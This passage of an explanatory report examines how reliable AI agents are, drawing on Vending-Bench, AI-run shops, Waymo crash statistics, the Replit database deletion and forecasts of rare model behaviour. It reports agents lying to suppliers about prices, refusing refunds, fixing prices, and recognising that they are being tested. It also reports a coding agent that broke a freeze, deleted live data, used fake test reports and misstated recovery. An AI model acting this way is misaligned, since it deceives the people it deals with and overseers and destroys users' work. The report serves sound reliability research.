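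Other models also failed when handling deliveries. In its worst run, o3-mini assumed that goods had arrived while they were still in transit. It later began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before its order arrived, then sent the supplier daily threats that ended with a one-second deadline.

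A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages complaining or telling stories about itself. It eventually reread a delivery email, noticed that the email was sent after its failed attempt to restock, and tried again. This time the sub-agent filled the machine, and the agent made some sales.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

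Forgetting does not seem to explain why the models stopped selling. The oldest messages drop out of a model's view once its history passes 30,000 tokens, but Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models between the average day on which memory filled up and the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet's memory was full on day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32.

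That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose memory filled on day 111. Its mean and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from one run. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. But this correlation doesn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because agents that send more messages each day fill their memory in fewer days and also reach the 2,000-message limit sooner.

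Haiku's early failure is better evidence against forgetting as the main problem, since its memory wasn't full when sales stopped. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 30,000 or 10,000. One would expect the opposite if forgetting were mostly to blame. Long inputs may still have confused the models. Backlund and Petersson conclude only that growing input length cannot be the sole explanation, and their results support that.

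### A full year with newer models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run and extends it to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go bankrupt, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is only the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer raises it.

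The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column gives a calculated lower limit on each model's worst run.

| Model | Mean final balance | Published spread | Worst run cannot be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | $11,219 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | $2,806 |
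| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | $6,213 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | $4,267 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | $2,631 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – | – |

The original benchmark reported worst runs, but the new leaderboard shows only averages and an undefined spread. The lower limits assume that the spread is a standard error, the most pessimistic of the usual meanings. The worst of five runs can be at most four standard errors below the mean, which happens when the other four are equal. On this assumption, no run by the leaderboard's top ten models ended below about $2,100. If each model had six runs, as the later post seems to indicate, the lowest possible result would be about $700, still more than the agents started with.

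The leading models raised the average, and none of their runs ended in a loss, whereas two of Sonnet's original five failed to make money on an easier version of the business. Andon Labs also reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. But with only five runs, an occasional collapse could easily go unseen, and a good final balance can hide a terrible month. Weaker models still fail badly, and Grok 4.3 averaged only $35.

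Agents could also do much better in ordinary runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. The estimate does not come from a person actually playing.

An agent can score low without losing track of its business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected, often correctly, that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It is unclear whether the suspicion caused this caution, but the test is less like a real business for any model that remembers the published paper.

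Running a single kind of business is also a narrow test of an agent. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that simulate online shops and a supermarket, and notes that it is hard to tell from the final outcome alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

### When dishonesty pays

Vending-Bench 2 scores agents only on their bank balance, so an agent can improve its score by refusing a refund or lying to get a discount. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

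Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The written policy is also a reliability problem, because it can make one bad decision repeat for the rest of the year.

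GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied, so dishonesty does not explain the whole ranking. Misconduct also has not declined steadily. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement over deceptive earlier models and Fable 5 as a step back.

In a competitive version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected such deals about thirty times. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, but its refusal to fix prices can't be the reason, because there were no rivals to collude with.

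The simulation leaves out many of the consequences of this behaviour. A real supplier might check a claimed price and stop trading with the shop, and a customer might dispute the charge with their bank. An operator would need to count false claims and refused refunds separately from the average balance, because the balance can rise as both become more common.

### Project Vend moves the test into an office

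In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets of products, and customers paid on an iPad. Claudius's tools included notes, web search and Slack, the office messaging system, for talking to customers (Willison, *Project Vend*). Andon Labs helped with the physical work.

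The first phase lasted a month and lost money. Particle News reports that Claudius repeatedly set wrong prices and gave customers details of a payment account that did not exist. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes, a novelty item, far below cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. On 1 April, Claudius insisted it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to security staff. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it also promised refunds it never paid.

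Much of this differs from Sonnet's breakdown in the simulation. Claudius kept trading but lost money by making ordinary sales at bad prices. Checking only whether the agent was still operating would not have revealed these losses.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. *Project Vend* also lists web search, a customer database and a clearer view of the stock as additions. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third handled custom merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and its sourcing and pricing improved.

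Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated" as the phase went on. Counting bad weeks comes closer to measuring worst-case reliability than total profit does, because one excellent week cannot offset several poor ones in the count. But Anthropic combined the results from all locations, so a profit in San Francisco could hide a loss in London.

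Anthropic credits changes to the setup, and The Decoder mentions better software and more bureaucracy, but it is impossible to say how much each change helped. The models changed in the same period, and Anthropic kept adjusting the design throughout. Separating these effects would require running the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones, in similar shops.

The Decoder reports that the second-phase agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors. In a separate trial, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were trying to break the agent, so their success is weak evidence of how often it would fail with ordinary customers. Customers at AI companies may also test an agent more than most.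 By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). But ordinary customers also ask for discounts, and an agent that often agrees will lose money.

### Shops open to the public

In 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of larger businesses. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an agent called Mona that took over a café in Stockholm with a lease, a budget and full authority to run it. The article appeared in May, after only a couple of weeks of trading, so it can't show how the café did over the long term. Distill Intelligence puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, which doesn't show that the café made a profit, and mentions a loss on one event.

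Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. By August, one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but had forgotten it. After a reminder, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) links the case to agents' wider difficulty in acting without a prompt. This kind of failure is easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent fails to apply its own rule.

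*KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the shop was losing money in September but that its staff were satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. A shop that exists for publicity can still reveal real failures, but its profits are weaker evidence of what agents could earn elsewhere. This was also a single run, so nobody knows whether a second Luna, starting with the same shop and budget, would have lost money too.

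### Fifteen businesses and no profit

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* repeats the experiment with real money. Models from three companies each devised and ran five online businesses. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), the starting capital was $1,000, the trial lasted 77 hours, and two of the models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All fifteen businesses had lost money by early December.

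| Developer | Results of the five businesses | Mean | Worst | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | −$254 | 0 |
| Anthropic | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | −$503 | 11 |
| Google | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | −$311 | 1 |

Anthropic's model did better than Google's on average but had by far the worst single result. One of its five businesses, which sold funeral programs, accounted for half of its total losses, and the other four lost an average of $128. Google's model lost similar amounts in four of its five attempts. With only five results, the tail average for the worst fifth is just the worst result, so it could be very different if Andon Labs ran the test again.

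OpenAI's model had the smallest loss but sold nothing. As in the original Vending-Bench, an agent that spends little can look safer than one that trades, so the results have to show how much business each agent did alongside its loss.

The newest models had bad runs in this trial, while the leaders in the simulation avoided them, but the tasks were different. Vending-Bench 2 supplies a product and a steady flow of customers, whereas these agents had to find both. They also had only 77 hours, which left little time to earn back their startup costs. A longer trial would be needed to distinguish businesses that started slowly from those that would have kept losing money.

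## Counting crashes per mile in driverless cars

Andon Labs' shop trials gave each model a handful of runs at most, too few to show how often a run goes badly. Driverless cars have a much longer record. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The cars act on their own for long periods in real traffic, though they are not language-model agents. US law requires Waymo to report their crashes, and dividing the reported crashes by the miles driven gives a failure rate per mile.

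### How Waymo builds the comparison

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Waymo selects the crashes from its own reports in which a car with no human driver hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. It groups them by outcome: any injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. The groups overlap, since a crash with a serious injury also counts as one with an injury.

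The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing crashes by total miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

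Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and six times downtown. If Waymo's cars do three quarters of their driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles, even if the citywide average is 4. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

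| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo, and the crash counts are calculated from them. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They assume that crashes are independent and that the human benchmark is known exactly. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on three crashes, but people driving the same distance would have had about 58, so the reduction is not in doubt.

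The average combines kinds of crash that differ widely in how far they fall below the benchmark. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

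The measured reduction in injuries depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo's own injury rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco looks much better than its 65% reduction in Los Angeles mainly because San Francisco's benchmark is so high.

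The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

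IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that results for a single city depend heavily on the method. For all cities combined, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes. In its reply to the study, quoted in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo pointed to its own earlier figure of 79% over 56.7 million miles. This agreement is the best evidence that the overall result isn't a product of Waymo's choices.

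The correction for unreported injuries also has only a modest effect. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag result, which has no such correction, would stay at 82%.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data help address the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Nobody has good figures for miles driven by sober people, or for taxi drivers, so a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi still lacks the most relevant comparison.

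The results also apply only to the roads in the data. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the cities gets much snow, either.

Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for other companies' cars, because NHTSA requires the companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, but could not say whether that was many or few for the distance driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers. This method can be used for every company, but a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type per mile would have the same mix.

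### The rule of three

Serious failures may be so rare that a test contains none. Suppose an agent has probability p of failing in each of n independent runs. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

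p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. To support a claim that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, an operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The same rule gives the 300 tasks per band that Kwa suggests for a 99% time horizon.

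An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day reaches 3,000 in about seven hours, while one that handles ten a day needs 300 days. If one run fails, the number of runs required rises from 3,000 to about 4,740.

The rule also works for miles. In 2016 the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the fatality rate of the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4. At a rate of 1.4, about 214 million miles would be enough.

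Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's figure, but they don't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone. Also, RAND's national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

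The rule is a useful check on perfect scores. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had none there. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without one put the upper bound on the crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles put the upper bound at 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash.

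### Why old miles lose their value

The rule of three assumes that the failure probability stays the same for all n runs, but a software update can change it. Suppose an operator has recorded 3,000 runs without a failure, 2,700 before an update and 300 since. All 3,000 runs together give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability, but the 300 runs since the update give an upper bound of 1%. If the update was small, the earlier runs are still some evidence about the new version. The operator has to judge how much weight to give them, and can't estimate that weight from the data until the new version has a long record.

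Waymo pools data from all its software releases. It argues that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data would make each estimate less certain. It is partly right about recent miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026, which is more than a third of the total. At the average rate, those 100 million miles would include about 67 injury crashes, enough to estimate that half-year's injury rate to within about 25%. They would include only one crash with a serious injury, so Waymo has little choice but to include data from older software when it estimates rates for the worst outcomes.

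A crash record is weaker evidence of safety in a new setting, because the earlier miles may include no examples of the new danger. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its long record on city streets included no freeway construction zones.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
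|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | One car, then five, drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 25–29 June | Waymo resumed freeway driving and finished installing a software fix |
| 1 October – 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight more times, and Waymo updated the software again |
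| 9 November | Three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California banned Waymo from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo announced a pause in freeway rides across the country |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls |

The events up to May come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. The version that NHTSA received in July records that every driverless car had the fix by 29 June.

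The fix did not last. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more incidents in October and early November, then three just days after the second update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that the repeated entries endangered construction workers and that one car had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. The new recall for closed lanes appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It had already installed the fix for the other recall, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

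According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so they would be missing from its crash statistics even if the comparison included freeways. But an average can hide a problem like this even when people are hurt. Suppose all thirteen cars that entered construction zones in April and May had injured someone, and Waymo had counted those crashes. The number of injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 196, and the reduction in such crashes would have dropped from 82% to 81%. If all thirteen injuries had been serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have dropped from 95% to 72%. Reporting each level of severity separately makes a concentrated danger much harder to miss.

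The incidents were also far from independent. Of the 24 entries in the table, fifteen happened on three days. If they had been spread at random over the seven months, the chance of seven falling on any given day would have been well below one in a million. The cars shared software and met the same cones on the same road, so when one misread them, others did too. Human drivers also make mistakes at confusing roadworks, but they don't all have the same defect.

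Shared failures make a record without failures less convincing. Imagine an agent that has completed 3,000 runs without failing, 100 runs in each of 30 kinds of situation. If it always succeeds or always fails in a given kind of situation, the operator has really made 30 independent tests. The upper bound on the share of situations that would defeat it is then about 3/30, or 10%, and not 0.1%. When failures are only partly shared, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

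n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, which raises the upper bound to 1.1%.

The same arithmetic shows how long it takes to confirm a repair. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent and the cars kept driving as much as before, Waymo would need two weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about twenty weeks to be confident of a tenfold drop. Because the incidents come in clusters, confirming a repair takes longer than these estimates.

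Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

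### Applying the method to software agents

The rule of three and the separate counts by severity work for an agent as they do for a car, but the unit of exposure is harder to choose. Distance is convenient for cars because they record it automatically and more driving brings more chances to crash. An agent's requests vary much more than miles do. An agent that answers 10,000 questions about opening hours and issues 50 refunds has had only 50 chances to send money to the wrong person. Its operator should count misdirected refunds per refund, and deleted files per task in which the agent could delete something.

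Complete reporting is harder to achieve for AI agents than for driverless cars. A car's sensors detect a collision, and the law requires the company to report it. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong person, the operator may not notice, and no agency collects reports of such errors from every operator. An operator can estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample of finished jobs by hand, but the sample will usually miss the rarest failures.

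Office work also has no equivalent of police records. METR's human results for software tasks were not meant to measure how reliable people are. A company could make its own benchmark by giving employees a random sample of the agent's requests and having someone grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. It would need to match the requests, as Waymo matches streets, because many companies give agents the easy requests and pass the hard ones to people. Comparing the ordinary error rates of agents and people would therefore make the agent look better than it is.

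Shared failures are likely to be at least as serious for agents, because thousands of companies can use the same model and a provider can update it for all of them at once. But a shared fault also lets an operator learn about every copy from one failure. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but did not stop for a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that on the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. An operator whose agent sends one refund to the wrong customer can likewise stop every copy from issuing refunds that afternoon, before anyone knows how often the mistake would have happened again.

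## Severe failures too rare to appear in a test

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent belonged to Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted about the project almost daily. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later confirmed the deletion, but most of the other details come from Lemkin and the agent's messages.

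### Nine days with a coding agent

The first week went well, and Lemkin built a prototype in a few hours, according to an article from The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). By 17 July, the seventh day, he had run up more than $600 in extra charges and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was using invented data and false test reports to hide bugs.

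Lemkin had declared a freeze on the project. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After a database query returned an empty result, the agent ran commands that wiped the live data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Gizmodo dates the deletion to the eighth day, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered it on the ninth.

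When Lemkin asked, the agent admitted the deletion but said he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

SaaStr describes the false statement as an attempt at concealment, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may simply have been mistaken, a possibility that Fortune (2025) also raises. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it.

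The deletion was possible because Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live data. Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Replit's current documentation describes a further barrier, a read-only copy through which the agent reads live data. SaaStr still considered enforcing a freeze an unsolved problem. On 20 July, the agent had broken another freeze seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce one.

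A success rate would barely reflect any of this. Suppose Lemkin made 300 requests in those nine days and the agent handled 270 properly, a rate of 90%. Replacing one of those 270 successes with the deletion would lower the rate to 89.7%, and so would replacing it with a button in the wrong colour. The false statement about recovery might not count at all, since it answered a question outside any task, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

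### Frequency times harm

The simplest way to include severity is to multiply the frequency of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results:

L = Σ r_i h_i

Here r_i is the number of failures of kind i per task, h_i is the average harm per failure of that kind, and L is the expected loss per task. The table compares two imaginary agents, C and D, which each fail 100 times in 10,000 tasks.

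| Kind of failure | Cost of each | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has to redo the task | $10 | 60 | 95 |
| A customer needs compensation | $500 | 40 | 4 |
| The company loses a database | $200,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected loss per task | | $2.06 | $20.30 |

Both agents have a 99% success rate, but D costs ten times as much to run. In a short test, D would probably look cheaper than C. D has a 95% chance of never losing a database in 500 tasks, and without that failure its expected loss is $0.30 per task, a seventh of C's.

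The costs need a realistic scale. The Princeton safety score weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as the mildest, whereas the ratio here is 20,000. With the Princeton weights, D would look safer than C.

Expected loss also depends most on the failure the operator knows least about. After 500 tasks without a lost database, the rule of three puts the rate of such losses at up to 0.6%. If each one costs $200,000, that rate would add $1,200 to the expected loss per task. The true expected loss per task could therefore be anywhere from 30 cents to about $1,200, and only a far longer test would narrow the range much.

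Reducing the harm from a rare failure is often easier than measuring how often it occurs. If the company keeps a backup it can restore for $2,000, D's expected loss falls to $0.50 per task, and D becomes the cheaper agent even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Replit's separation of the databases similarly limits what a wrong command can reach.

Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible damage. A business with $100,000 in the bank wouldn't survive D's worst failure, however low the average cost. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money abroad, therefore need a separate limit outside the agent. Lemkin's eleven warnings were only text that the agent could ignore. SaaStr recommends that a person authorise any access to live systems and that software log every action. An operator can also use the log to count the forbidden actions that the agent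 attempted and the software blocked. These should be more common than completed disasters, so they give an earlier warning.

The worst events are worth describing individually. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists the Replit deletion as a separate incident with five press reports. A company that reads the entry can check whether its own agent is able to write to a live database. It could not learn of that risk from a severity score, such as the 95 out of 100 that the agent gave its own conduct at Lemkin's request. But a list of incidents doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

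### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

A test with no severe failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Anthropic, use near misses to predict what will happen when a model handles far more queries than anyone tested.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability p of producing a bad output. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate p by running the query many times and counting the bad outputs. If the bad output is one specific text, the tester can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

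The tester then converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores in the sample and fits a straight line to them:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are fitted constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to such a line.

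Finally, the tester extends the line. Among n queries, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in n exceeds, so S is 1/n and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the equation before it.)

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between those two points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line is straight, −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

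| Number of queries | Highest probability of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the sample) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the sample) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29% |

No query in the sample came close to failing regularly, but the line predicts that the worst of a billion queries would fail almost a third of the time.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose probability of a bad output, p_i, exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once, 1 − Π(1 − p_i). This chance can be high even if every p_i is small, because the risks add up over many queries.

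### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous substances and tested them on versions of Claude from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a bad output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000, and the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The simpler method assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve.

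| Forecast | Extending the line | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| At least one bad output (sample of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But the probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

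A second experiment is closer to an agent's work. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no assistant in the sample had favoured the bad choice, which are the cases that need a forecast. The task was also much simpler than acting through tools for hours, since the model only had to pick an answer.

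### When the sample lacks a kind of input

The forecast assumes that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from past use or a small trial, but acknowledge that users may change what they ask. They didn't test such changes.

Even a truly random sample can produce a misleading forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, compared with only 34% of the time in the original experiments.

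They trace the difference to rare kinds of input. In one of their tests, a simulated agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contain many traps. A random sample of 96 grids has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 grids has a 94% chance of including at least one. When the sample includes none, its highest scores come from grids without traps, so a line fitted to those scores contains no information about what the agent does near a trap. Jones and colleagues' requests were probably more alike than those of real users, because they generated all the requests for each substance with a single prompt to one model.

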